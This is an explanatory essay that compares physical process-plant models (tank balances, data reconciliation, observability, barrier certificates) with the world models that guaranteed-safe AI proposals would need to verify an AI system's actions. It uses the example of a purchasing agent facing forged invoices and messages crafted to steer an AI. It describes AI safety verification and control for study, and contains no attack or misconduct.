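# Why physical plants are easier to model than the open-ended environments of advanced AI

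## What a plant model is and what a world model for AI would have to be

A process plant is an industrial installation, such as a refinery or a water treatment works, that transforms materials or energy under continuous control. Its engineers rely on a plant model, a set of equations derived from physics or fitted to data that predicts how the plant's temperatures, levels, flows and compositions respond to its inputs. Such models are good enough to support decisions about safety. Some AI researchers want a similar mathematical model of the world around an advanced AI system, which could be used to prove that the system's actions are acceptable before it takes them. The two kinds of model share a good deal of mathematics but differ in what they have to describe, as the example of a very small plant shows.

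### A tank with a pipe in and a pipe out

Water runs into a tank at a rate q_in and a pump takes it out at a rate q_out, both in cubic metres per hour. The tank has a constant cross-section of A square metres, and the water stands at a height h. Skogestad (2009), in *Process dynamics*, a textbook chapter for chemical engineers, starts from a general balance: the change in what a vessel holds equals what enters minus what leaves, plus what forms inside and minus what disappears there. For mass, the last two terms are zero. If the density of the water is constant too, the balance of mass becomes a balance of volume, and since the volume is A times h,

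A dh/dt = q_in − q_out.

If a tank has a cross-section of 10 square metres, an inflow of 12 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 7, its level rises by half a metre an hour.

The level h is the state of this system. A state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines a system's future behaviour in the model. If the water is at 3 metres, its future level doesn't depend on whether it rose or fell to get there. The pump rate is the input, the quantity that operators can set. The inflow is a disturbance, because it comes from upstream and operators can't control it. The level gauge reading is the measurement, which may be off by a few centimetres.

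A real plant needs many more equations. *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli, 2026) simulates a plant in which a reactor feeds a thirty-stage distillation column and unconverted material returns to the reactor. The base model has 134 states. Someone can list them all, and the list does not grow while the plant runs.

### What engineers use the equations for

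Skogestad's list of uses includes training simulators for operators, tuning controllers, and studying hazards, such as what happens if a particular valve closes. Engineers also use models earlier, when they are designing the plant. Territo and colleagues compared four ways of arranging heat exchangers in their plant. The arrangement that recovered the most heat had a damping ratio of 0.013, against about 0.16 for the other three; a ratio near zero means that oscillations hardly die away after a disturbance. When the simulated throughput rose by 10 per cent, the reactor temperature in that design swung between 356 and 372 kelvin about every 23 minutes, while the other designs settled. An engineer can therefore reject the design before buying any equipment.

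The same work shows that a simplification can serve one purpose and fail at another. The damping ratio comes from a linearised model, which replaces the full equations with straight-line approximations around the normal operating point and so ignores what happens when a valve reaches its limit. It ranked the four designs correctly but was much worse at identifying which of 2,016 simulated runs would end in sustained oscillation. Eighty-two did, and Territo and colleagues had to accept 173 false alarms to catch 60 of them using the damping ratio alone. A statistical classifier that used data from the first 100 minutes after each upset caught the same number with 5 false alarms.

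Once a plant is running, engineers can connect its model to sensors, whose live measurements keep the model up to date. Such a model is called a digital twin. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes the usual progression from a design model built before the process exists, to a twin of each working unit for monitoring and control, and then to a linked set of twins for the whole plant. Most twins of chemical processes are still based on first principles, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026). Models learned purely from data can be very accurate under conditions like those in their training data, but outside those conditions they are not guaranteed to obey thermodynamics.

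Engineers also distinguish between verifying a model and validating it, and the distinction matters for AI. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) defines verification as checking that the computer code solves the model's equations correctly. Validation means checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use, and a model can fail this check even if its code solves the equations correctly.

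### The three components of guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a contested family of proposals for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its environment. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

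For the tank, the world model is the balance equation with some limits on the flows, and the specification is that the level stays below 5 metres. Both fit on a sheet of paper, and an engineer working by hand can serve as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as something that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The tank equation takes a level and two flows and returns a single number, the rate at which the level changes. A world model needs a more complex output to represent ignorance. It uses a probability distribution for events whose odds someone can estimate, and a set of distributions when no one can estimate the odds.

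The definition also requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to err towards allowing too many possibilities. The model can leave out irrelevant facts, such as the water's colour when the specification concerns only the level in a tank. But the detail required grows quickly as specifications become more ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Its world model would have to be very detailed, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world.

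The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on these ideas, at first stated the aim even more broadly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) envisaged a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job would be to fully understand what another AI system would do to the real world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn such models for themselves, in a form that can both make predictions and be formally analysed.

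### When a proof about a model protects the world

A proof of this kind is about the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson as saying that the formal guarantee for the Mars lander Perseverance covered the running of its onboard software, and that nothing was proved about the physical landing. The essay accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee as long as it is sound.

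Suppose the tank's cross-section is 10 square metres and nobody can predict the inflow, but the supply pipe cannot carry more than 12 cubic metres an hour. The pump takes at most six minutes to start and then removes at least 15 cubic metres an hour. The gauge is accurate to within 10 centimetres. The water starts low, and a controller switches the pump on when the gauge reads 4 metres and off when it reads 3. In the worst case, the true level is already 4.1 metres when the pump is switched on. Six minutes of full inflow with no outflow add 12 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.12 metres. After that, the pump removes water faster than the pipe can supply it. The level therefore never passes 4.22 metres, so the claim that it stays below 5 metres is true.

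Nothing in that argument forecasts the level, which might be 3.2 metres this afternoon or 3.9. The claim is accurate without being exact.

The argument uses a nondeterministic model of the inflow, which is a set of possible behaviours, anything from zero to 12 cubic metres an hour, with no probabilities attached. The proof must cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people, whose behaviour no one can model both accurately and transparently.

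The result is a sound over-approximation, which is a model that includes every behaviour of the real system and may also allow others. If the real inflow never exceeds 9, the model allows surges that never happen, and the firm may have bought a bigger pump than it needed, but the guarantee still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues formalise this with coarse states, which for the tank might be "below 4 metres", "4 to 5 metres" and "above 5 metres". Their definition pairs every real state with one or more coarse states and requires each step the real system can take to have a counterpart in the coarse model.

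Suppose a contractor connects a second supply pipe without telling the person who maintains the model, and the inflow rises to 30. Every line of the proof is still correct, but the water passes 5 metres half an hour after the controller switches on the pump. Letting the inflow in the model take any value would make the model sound but useless, because no pump can keep up with an unlimited inflow, so the proof would fail. A world model has to cover what actually happens but rule out enough other possibilities that something useful can be proved from it. Most of the difficulty of modelling environments other than plants comes from meeting both requirements at once.

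A model can also be sound only most of the time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after a thousand steps and about 37 per cent after ten thousand.

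### An agent that buys for a firm

A contrasting example is an AI agent that runs a firm's purchasing by email and on the web. It reads requests from staff, compares suppliers, negotiates prices, places orders and authorises payments. The firm wants guarantees that money goes only to genuine suppliers for goods it ordered, and that the production line never stops for lack of a part.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a world model for a self-driving car. It covers the other components of the car, the agents and objects around it, physical surroundings such as weather and the layout of the road, and the people involved, with their preferences and objectives. The same headings, plus one for fraud, give a first list for the purchasing agent:

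- the firm's own stock records, budgets, approval rules and payment software, with the errors and delays in each;
- the suppliers, with their prices, capacity and solvency, and the people or software agents who answer their email;
- shipping, customs, exchange rates, the law, and websites that change without notice;
- the firm's staff, including what they meant by a vague request and how closely they go on checking the agent once it has a good record;
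- anyone who wants to cheat the agent, with forged invoices, lookalike websites, or messages worded to steer an AI model.

The model could treat the suppliers as the tank model treats the inflow, and allow them to do anything. Part of the guarantee about payments would still hold. If the payment software releases money only to accounts on an approved list, one can prove this from the software alone. But suppliers change banks. When a message arrives with new account details and an employee confirms it, the model again has to include the employee and a possible forger. The guarantee about the production line would fail, since a supplier who may do anything may never deliver. A proof that the line keeps running has to rule out some things that suppliers might do, and each exclusion is an assumption about people that may be false.

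The state is also harder to specify. One number sums up everything in the tank's past that matters to its future, but the purchasing agent's past matters through what other people remember of it. A supplier who felt cheated in March may quote a higher price in June, so a sufficient state would have to include that grievance, which no instrument measures.

### Five properties that make plants easier

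Five properties account for much of the difference. Plants obey conservation laws, under which mass or energy that enters a system must leave it, accumulate or be converted in ways that can be accounted for, so a modeller can rule out most imaginable behaviours before measuring anything. Their states are bounded. A tank's level, for example, must lie between empty and full, and good control keeps it well inside those limits. Plants also change slowly. Levels and temperatures usually take minutes or hours to move, and a pump will behave much the same next month as it does today. They are well instrumented, because designers can put sensors where operators need them to work out the state. Finally, they contain few adversaries or people acting strategically, and predicting a tank's water level does not change how the water flows.

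The differences between plants and open-ended environments are a matter of degree. Skogestad points out that the amount of a chemical component is not conserved when it reacts, so its balance needs an extra term for the reaction, whose rate has to be found by experiment. The reactor that Territo and colleagues simulated would be unstable at its operating point without its controllers. The National Academies warn that over its lifetime a physical system can enter states far from those anyone envisaged when they first verified its model. Attackers can also now reach connections in power grids and water systems that once ran over dedicated wires, because those connections now run over the internet (ARIA, 2025).

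The purchasing agent's world also has structure. The firm's ledger has to balance, its warehouse holds a finite number of pallets, and a scan at the loading bay is a measurement much like a gauge reading. In May 2026, Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, gave examples in *Safeguarded AI* of systems the programme hopes to model formally, including water and wastewater operations, supply chains and inventory management.

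## Theory: conservation laws and sensors

Suppose a drain pipe at the bottom replaces the pump that set the outflow from the tank in the previous section. The balance A dh/dt = q_in − q_out still holds, but it doesn't specify how the outflow now depends on the height of the water. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan, 2022) works through this case. An experimenter holds the level at several heights, measures the outflow at each, and fits a curve to the measurements. The curve may be a straight line, q_out = kh, or a square root, q_out = k√h, and in both cases the constant k has to be estimated from the data.

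### What a balance fixes and what it leaves to experiment

Chemical engineers call a relationship like this a constitutive equation. Other examples are formulas for reaction rates and for heat flow through a wall. Conservation laws determine the form of a plant model, and constitutive equations supply the terms that those laws don't specify.

Conservation laws supply much of the model of a reactor that makes ammonia. One molecule of nitrogen combines with three of hydrogen to give two of ammonia, and the reaction neither creates nor destroys atoms. As Tamhane and Mah (1985) explain in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, the balances for the three gases therefore contain reaction terms with coefficients of −1, −3 and +2. Each coefficient is multiplied by the rate of the reaction. If 10 moles of nitrogen are consumed each second, so are 30 moles of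 hydrogen, and 20 moles of ammonia form. Engineers can calculate these proportions from the chemical equation and need experiments only to find the rate.

A model that conserves mass exactly can still be wrong in its fitted terms. Suppose the tank's level has settled at 4 metres with an inflow of 12 cubic metres an hour. A straight-line outflow law with k = 3 fits this observation, and so does a square-root law with k = 6. Both models conserve mass, but if the inflow rises to 15, the straight-line model predicts that the level will settle at 5 metres, and the square-root model predicts 6.25. If the walls are 6 metres high, only the square-root model predicts an overflow. No amount of data gathered at 4 metres will show which model is right. Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan warn that routine operating data usually contain little information that distinguishes rival models, and they recommend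 experiments designed to do so.

Even a model based on a well-chosen law can become less accurate over time. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) lists ageing equipment, uncertain parameters and unmodelled dynamics as reasons why predictions from physical mechanisms deviate systematically from measurements.

Some engineers keep the balance equations and use machine learning for the uncertain part. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla et al., 2024) describes two common ways to do this. One puts a learned reaction rate inside a material balance. This works well when the balances are right and only the rate is in doubt, but if the balances have the wrong structure, it should do no better than a purely physical model. The other adds a learned correction to the output of a complete physical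 model. This can make up for a faulty structure, but the correction may be useless when conditions differ drastically from those in the training data.

*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) uses the first arrangement. Its model keeps the balances for a polymer reactor, and a neural network learns only the contribution of the radicals, the reactive fragments that make the polymer chains grow. On a recipe that was not in the training data, the model predicted conversion (the share of the raw material that has reacted) with a root-mean-square error of 0.013. Networks that learned the whole dynamics from the same limited data did substantially worse.

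### Three meters on a split pipe

Once a plant is running, engineers can also use the balances to check its instruments. In an example similar to one in OpenModelica's *Data Reconciliation*, a guide to simulation software, a pipe splits into two branches. The inlet meter reads 101 cubic metres an hour, and the branch meters read 61 and 36. If the flow is steady and nothing leaks, the branch flows must add up to the inlet flow. The branch readings add up to 97, which is 4 less than the inlet reading, so at least one reading is wrong.

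Data reconciliation is the standard method for dealing with such a gap. It looks for the smallest adjustments to the readings that make them balance. Suppose the errors of the three meters are independent, average zero and have equal variances. The method then chooses flows x₁, x₂ and x₃ to minimise

(x₁ − 101)² + (x₂ − 61)² + (x₃ − 36)², subject to x₁ = x₂ + x₃.

The solution splits the gap equally, lowering the inlet figure by 4/3 and raising each branch figure by 4/3, which gives 99.67, 62.33 and 37.33.

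Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, give the general formula. Let y be the list of readings, B a matrix with one row for each balance (here the single row 1, −1, −1), and Σ the matrix of the meters' error variances and covariances. The reconciled values are

x̂ = y − ΣBᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹By.

The product By is the gap of 4, and the terms in front of it determine how much of the gap each meter absorbs. When the errors are independent, each meter's share is proportional to its variance. If the inlet meter had four times the variance of each branch meter, it would absorb two thirds of the gap, and the adjusted readings would be 98.33, 61.67 and 36.67.

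The reconciled figures are also more precise than the readings, because the conservation law adds information. If the meters have equal variances, the reconciled inlet flow is (2 × 101 + 61 + 36)/3, and its variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/9, or two thirds, of the variance of one meter. The same is true for each branch, so the typical error falls by about 18 per cent without new instruments.

The gain grows with the number of balances. Narasimhan and Bhatt simulated 1,000 sets of noisy readings from a process with six flows and four balances. Reconciliation cut the typical error by 28 to 61 per cent, depending on the stream. When only three of the six streams had meters, the balances still determined the other three flows. But the estimate of one metered flow did not improve, because no balance connected it to the other two meters. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* cites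 an early simulation of a network with 61 streams, in which total error fell by 42 to 60 per cent.

These results assume that meters err at random. According to *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024), all industrial measurements also contain systematic errors, which bias the reconciled values. Suppose the true flows at the split are 101, 65 and 36, so the meter that reads 61 is 4 too low and the other two are right. Reconciliation moves the low reading a third of the way towards its true value but shifts the two correct readings away from theirs, so the total absolute error rises from 4 to 5.33.

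### Finding the faulty meter

Engineers therefore test the gap before they divide it among the meters. The gap combines three independent meter errors, so if each error has a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. A gap of 4 is then 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time, so an engineer would suspect a faulty meter. If the meters were half as precise, chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

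A single balance doesn't show which meter is at fault. Tamhane and Mah prove that when there is only one balance, every meter in it gets the same test score, whatever the readings. A leak of 4 at the junction would also produce the same gap. The remedy is to add another balance. Suppose the branch whose meter reads 61 has a second meter downstream. If the second meter reads 65, the total is right (65 + 36 = 101), and the first meter is the one that disagrees with the others. If the second meter also reads 61, the likely causes are the inlet meter, the meter on the other branch, or a leak.

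Tamhane and Mah give an example in which two streams enter a process unit and two leave. A balance on total flow alone gives every meter a score of 0.625, far too low to suggest an error. They then use the known composition of each stream to write separate balances for three chemical components. Testing all three balances together gives two meters scores of 2.73 and 2.62 in absolute value, above the threshold of 2.49. Each component balance passes when tested by itself, because the errors in the two bad meters roughly cancel.

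In an example of an ammonia plant, two hydrogen meters have identical scores, and leaving out either one makes the remaining data consistent. But leaving out one of them implies negative hydrogen flows in five streams, which is physically impossible, so the other meter, on the feed, is probably the faulty one.

### Working out a level that no gauge measures

Reconciliation needs more measurements than the bare minimum. Many plants have fewer gauges than states, so operators need to know whether they can work out the states they don't measure. A system is observable if they can work out its full state from its measurements over time. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable from the inputs and observable from the outputs. The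 rest of the system could be different without changing that relation.

Consider two tanks in series. Water runs into the upper tank at a rate u, drains from there into the lower tank, and then drains away. With suitable units, each tank drains at a rate equal to its level, and the balances are

dh₁/dt = u − h₁ for the upper tank,
dh₂/dt = h₁ − h₂ for the lower tank.

If only the lower tank has a gauge, the upper level can be calculated from the lower tank's balance, which rearranges to h₁ = h₂ + dh₂/dt. For example, if the lower level is 2 metres and rising at half a metre a minute, the upper level must be 2.5 metres. If only the upper tank has a gauge, it would read the same whether the lower tank was full or empty, because the upper tank's balance doesn't contain h₂.

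Kalman's rank test does the same for any linear system with constant coefficients. The balances are written as dx/dt = Fx + Gu, where x lists the n states and u the inputs, and the measurement as y = Cx. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CF, CF², ..., CFⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. C corresponds to the reading, CF to what the states contribute to its rate of change, and the later terms to what they contribute to its higher derivatives.

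For the two tanks, F has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, −1). With a gauge on the lower tank, C is (0, 1) and CF is (1, −1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and both levels are observable. With a gauge on the upper tank, C is (1, 0) and CF is (−1, 0). One row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1 and the lower level is not observable.

Bequette analyzes three tanks in his lecture slides *Observability & Controllability*. A gauge on the last tank reveals all three levels, a gauge on the middle tank reveals two, and a gauge on the first tank reveals only its own. In his numerical example, the last tank's level is 0, then 0.3791, then 0.5518 units above normal at half-minute intervals. He works out from these readings that the first two tanks started one unit above normal.

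Whether engineers can estimate an unmeasured tank level depends on the piping as well as the gauges. In a University of Toronto exercise, the flow between two tanks depends on the difference between their levels, and students estimate the first tank's level from the second's. Because each level affects the other here, a gauge on either tank would be enough to estimate both.

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and does not account for noise. Suppose the gauge on the lower tank may be off by 1 centimetre in either direction, and an operator compares two readings taken six seconds apart. The measured rise could be wrong by 2 centimetres over those six seconds, or 20 centimetres a minute, which would make the estimate of the upper level wrong by about 20 centimetres. Taking readings over a longer period reduces this error.

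An operator can sometimes estimate a level that has no gauge. If only the upper tank had one, the operator could guess the lower level and run that tank's balance forward on a computer. Any error in the guess would shrink to less than 1 per cent of its original size within five minutes, because the water assumed at the start drains out of the simulated tank. But the estimate relies entirely on the model being right. If the lower tank sprang a leak, the calculation would still give the level for a tank without one.

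### Soft sensors

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that uses readings from available instruments to estimate a quantity that no instrument measures continuously. Working out the upper level from the lower gauge is a simple example. A more general one is the Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements as they arrive. Most of the recent research that Lawrence and colleagues surveyed is on soft sensors fitted to historical data, with little or no physics.

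Soft sensors usually estimate product quality. A plant records temperatures, pressures and flows continuously, but staff may sample the product only once per eight-hour shift or once a day. The soft sensor estimates quality between samples. Other soft sensors infer chemical concentrations from instruments that record a whole spectrum. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) points out that advanced control methods can't work without reliable real-time values for such quantities.

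Soft sensors lose accuracy when the plant moves to new operating conditions, for instance after a change in demand or raw material prices. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the survey adapt to new data. Of 534 publications that Lawrence and colleagues classified, only 13 reported use in industry, though they note that companies may not publish everything they install. When an installed soft sensor drifts away from the laboratory results, engineers retrain it on recent data or shift its output towards the latest samples. Both repairs depend on the laboratory, which measures the quantity of interest directly but slowly.

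### Rumours and intentions

The purchasing agent from the previous section works mostly with information, such as which suppliers are reliable and what a part ought to cost. Information, unlike water, is not conserved. If 101 cubic metres of water an hour enter a junction, 101 must leave it. But a buyer who gets an email from a supplier about a coming shortage can forward it to fifty colleagues and still have it. Fifty more people may then believe in the shortage without anyone else having to stop believing in it. No equation connects the amount of belief in one place with the amount in another, so a false report leaves no gap like the one at the split pipe.

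Storing and sending an email takes energy, but a true message takes the same amount as a false one of the same length. Even a perfect energy balance for the mail server would therefore not help the agent tell which messages are true.

Intentions raise a problem of observability. Suppose one supplier is honest and another plans to disappear after receiving a large prepayment. Until then, both answer emails promptly and ship small orders on time. The agent sees the same outputs from two different states and can't tell them apart by collecting more of the same outputs, just as an observer can't work out the level in the lower tank by taking more readings from the upper one.

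A supplier in trouble may pay its own creditors late, and a credit score works much like a soft sensor built on such signs. Lenders can calibrate the score against past defaults, which serve roughly the same purpose as laboratory samples. But a default may become known only months after the decision that led to it, and a supplier who planned to cheat but changed its mind leaves nothing to calibrate against.

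People, unlike flow meters, also have reasons to misreport. A supplier asked whether the parts will arrive by June may win the order by saying yes. The agent could ask five suppliers how scarce a part is and average their answers, but averaging, like least squares in general, assumes that the errors average zero. If all five can charge more when buyers expect a shortage, they will probably all overstate the scarcity. Their answers may agree closely and still be wrong, and the agent has no conservation balance to check them against.

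### Ledgers, headcounts and budgets

Some of the quantities the agent deals with do balance. A firm's cash at the end of the month equals its opening cash plus receipts minus payments. Its headcount changes only when people join or leave. If the warehouse starts the month with 400 bearings, receives 100 and issues 130, it should have 370. If a count finds 352, the count is 18 short. This is the same equation as for the tank. As at the split pipe, a single balance can't show the cause of the gap, which could be a miscount, a short delivery or a theft. Accountants, like engineers, therefore add measurements. Before paying, they compare the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. If the order and the invoice are for 100 bearings but the warehouse received 96, the agent can withhold payment for the other four.

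Such identities, like the list of approved accounts, can support a guarantee that doesn't require a model of people. If the agent can draw on only one account, and that account has no overdraft, the agent can never pay out more than the account holds. Energy and computing budgets set limits in the same way. A data centre can't use more electricity than its supply delivers, and a program can't exceed an allowance of 1,000 processor-hours if the operating system enforces it.

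Ledgers are easier to falsify than water balances, however, because people write the entries. In Tamhane and Mah's example, the errors in two meters happened to cancel, and the separate balances all passed. A fraudster can make errors cancel deliberately, for example by forging a delivery record that exactly matches an invoice for goods that never arrived. A stock count would expose that fraud, but it can't check an invoice for consultancy, which involves no goods.

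The identities also leave most behaviour open. Narasimhan and Bhatt's six flows had four balances, so two flows were enough to determine the rest. A firm that divides a million pounds among 50 suppliers has one equation and 50 unknowns, so 49 of the amounts can still vary. The draining tank also needed more than its balance, but a fitted law such as k√h supplied it, and water will drain in much the same way next month. The firm would need a rule for how suppliers change their prices when an order doubles. An analyst could fit one to last year's quotes, but the suppliers could depart from it the next day, and the firm's accounts would balance at whatever price they chose.

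## Theory: bounded states and slow change

Conservation of mass determines how fast the water level in a tank changes, but it doesn't keep the level below the rim, because water that spills over obeys the same law. To keep the water in, engineers need a region that the level can't leave and enough time to act before it reaches the edge. They also need the plant to keep behaving as it did when they fitted their model to it.

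### Regions that a system cannot leave

An invariant set is a region of states that a system cannot leave once inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if every path that starts in the set stays in it.

*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version of the 1942 paper in which Mitio Nagumo showed how to recognise an invariant set, one that a system starting inside never leaves, without calculating any paths. The modern statement uses a smooth function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of the edge, meaning that the system never moves outwards there.

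Researchers rediscovered this result several times, and in the 2000s they turned it into a tool for proving that a danger zone is unreachable. The tool is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every state where the system may start;
- B is positive in every state in the danger zone;
- B never rises while the system runs.

To reach the danger zone, the system would have to raise B above zero, which the third condition rules out.

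### A tank that cannot overflow

The tank proof in the first section relied on a controller to start the pump in time. A separate safety device removes that reliance. For example, a tank might have walls 5 metres high and a cross-section of 2 square metres. Its supply pipe delivers at most 0.1 cubic metres a second, so the level can rise by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 metres a second. A controller runs the tank from day to day, and a separate level switch trips a shut-off valve when the water reaches a set height. The valve closes within 10 seconds of the trip.

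The level can rise by at most 0.5 metres in those 10 seconds, so the tank never overflows if the switch trips at 4.5 metres or lower.

The same argument in the form of a barrier certificate has to include time. "Level at most 5 metres" is not an invariant set, because a tank that stands at 4.9 metres with the valve open for another 10 seconds may overflow. Let x be the level, and let r be the number of seconds left until the valve is certain to be shut. When the switch trips, r is 10, and it then counts down to zero. The certificate is

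B = x + 0.05r − 5.

At the trip, x is at most 4.5 and 0.05r is 0.5, so B is at most zero. During the countdown, 0.05r falls by 0.05 every second and x rises by no more than that, so B can't rise. After the countdown the valve is shut, so x can't rise and neither can B. In an overflow x would be above 5, and B would be positive because r is never negative. So no overflow can happen.

This argument doesn't depend on how the controller works. The controller could be faulty, or it could be a neural network that nobody understands, but the worst it can do is leave the inlet open until the switch trips.

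Engineers can also limit the controller's choices. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a tank whose controller picks a new flow once per interval. If the interval lasts T seconds, the current level is x and the maximum level is M, the controller may pick any flow that raises the level by no more than (M − x)/T metres a second. With M at 5 metres and T at 10 seconds, the permitted rise is 0.2 metres a second when the level is 3 metres, but only 0.01 when it is 4.9. Even if the controller always picks the maximum flow, the level never exceeds M.

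Ames and colleagues describe a general version of this rule, the control barrier function. It lets the system approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly: dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A filter can then adjust another controller's proposed action by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality. Noise and modelling errors may still push a real system over the edge, in which case the same rule steers it back. That is useful if there is a margin beyond the edge, but of little help if crossing the edge spills petrol.

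### What the proof takes for granted

The overflow proof rests on at least six assumptions:

- The walls hold, and the cross-section is 2 square metres all the way up.
- Water enters only through the supply pipe, and never faster than 0.1 cubic metres a second.
- The switch trips at the true height. If it reads 10 centimetres low, the water can reach 5.1 metres.
- The valve closes within 10 seconds, including any delay in the switch and the wiring. If a worn valve takes 15 seconds, the water can reach 5.25 metres.
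- The valve stays shut until the level has fallen below the trip height.
- The trip works even if the controller has failed, and the controller can't override it.

Engineers can allow for known errors by lowering the trip. If the level reading is 10 centimetres low and the valve takes 15 seconds to operate, they would set the trip at 4.15 metres. But lowering the trip doesn't help if the trip itself fails. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated a petrol overfill at a unit that recovers fuel vapour. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) reports that the overfill protection was not independent of the basic control system, so when the control system failed, the protection failed too and petrol escaped.

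*HyPLC* (2019) shows how much such a proof depends on limits someone has to supply. The researchers translated the control program of a water treatment testbed into a form suitable for mathematical proof. Without limits on flow rates and times, either of two tanks could overflow, and a pump protecting the second tank from running low could drain the first. The proof succeeded only after they changed the program's thresholds to restrict the flows.

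KeYmaera X is software that checks every step of a proof. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), which applies it to chemical processes, notes that many of the techniques involved had predecessors that turned out to be unsound. Such software removes errors of reasoning, but someone still has to measure the physical values that the proof assumes, such as how long a valve takes to operate.

Most of the bounds in a plant exist because people built them. Tank walls hold water in, a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel passes a set value, and an interlock blocks an action until it is safe, for instance by keeping a burner off until a fan has cleared the furnace of gas. The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has one appendix on defining a tank's capacity and another on automatic overfill protection for petrol tanks. Firms have to pay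 for and maintain most of these bounds, so which environments are bounded is partly a matter of choice.

### Why past measurements predict future ones

A system is stationary if the rules or statistics governing it do not change over the period of interest, even if its readings vary. A tank's level can vary all day while the law relating its outflow to its level stays the same, and an engineer who fitted that law in March can use it in June if the drain pipe hasn't changed.

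Engineers call the fitting of dynamic models to measured inputs and outputs system identification. Stationarity makes it worthwhile, but the data also have to show the behaviour in question. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, give a simple model in which the output depends on the previous two inputs:

y(t) = a₁u(t−1) + a₂u(t−2).

Suppose the input stays at 1 and the output at 0.8. These data show only that a₁ + a₂ = 0.8, so the pairs (0.5, 0.3) and (0.8, 0) both fit. If an operator switches the input off, the first pair predicts an output of 0.3 one step later, and the second predicts zero. Engineers therefore disturb a steady plant on purpose to distinguish between such pairs.

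A test signal is persistently exciting of order n if it varies enough to determine n such coefficients. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), a sum of n/2 sine waves with different frequencies is enough, so two coefficients need one wave and ten need five. Engineers often use a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches the input irregularly between two values and so resembles a signal containing all frequencies.

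For nonlinear systems, the size of the disturbance matters too. Schoukens and Ljung show measurements from a fighter aircraft's wing, whose resonance frequency and damping changed with how hard the engineers shook it. The cause was friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A model fitted only to gentle shaking would not have included these changes.

The firm with the purchasing agent can run a few tests of this kind, such as varying the size of its orders. But it can't trigger a port strike or a supplier's bankruptcy as a test, and its records may contain no examples of either.

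### Change slow enough to follow

A slowly changing state gives a safety system time to act. The tank needs a margin equal to the fastest possible rise multiplied by the delay, or 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 metres. If the pipe delivered ten times as much water, the margin would be 5 metres, and the switch would have to trip when the tank was empty.

The rules of a plant also change, usually slowly. Deposits build up on the walls of heat exchangers and obstruct the flow of heat (fouling), and catalysts lose activity as they age. If fouling reduces an exchanger's heat transfer by 1 per cent a week, and engineers re-estimate it every week from the measured temperatures, their model is never much more than 1 per cent out. The weekly estimate would not protect them if heat transfer could drop by 30 per cent overnight. The model's accuracy therefore depends on how fast the plant drifts compared with how long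 engineers take to notice and correct for it. An iron catalyst for making ammonia may last for five to ten years, but some catalysts for cracking oil lose their activity within seconds, so a model that treated their activity as constant would fail almost at once.

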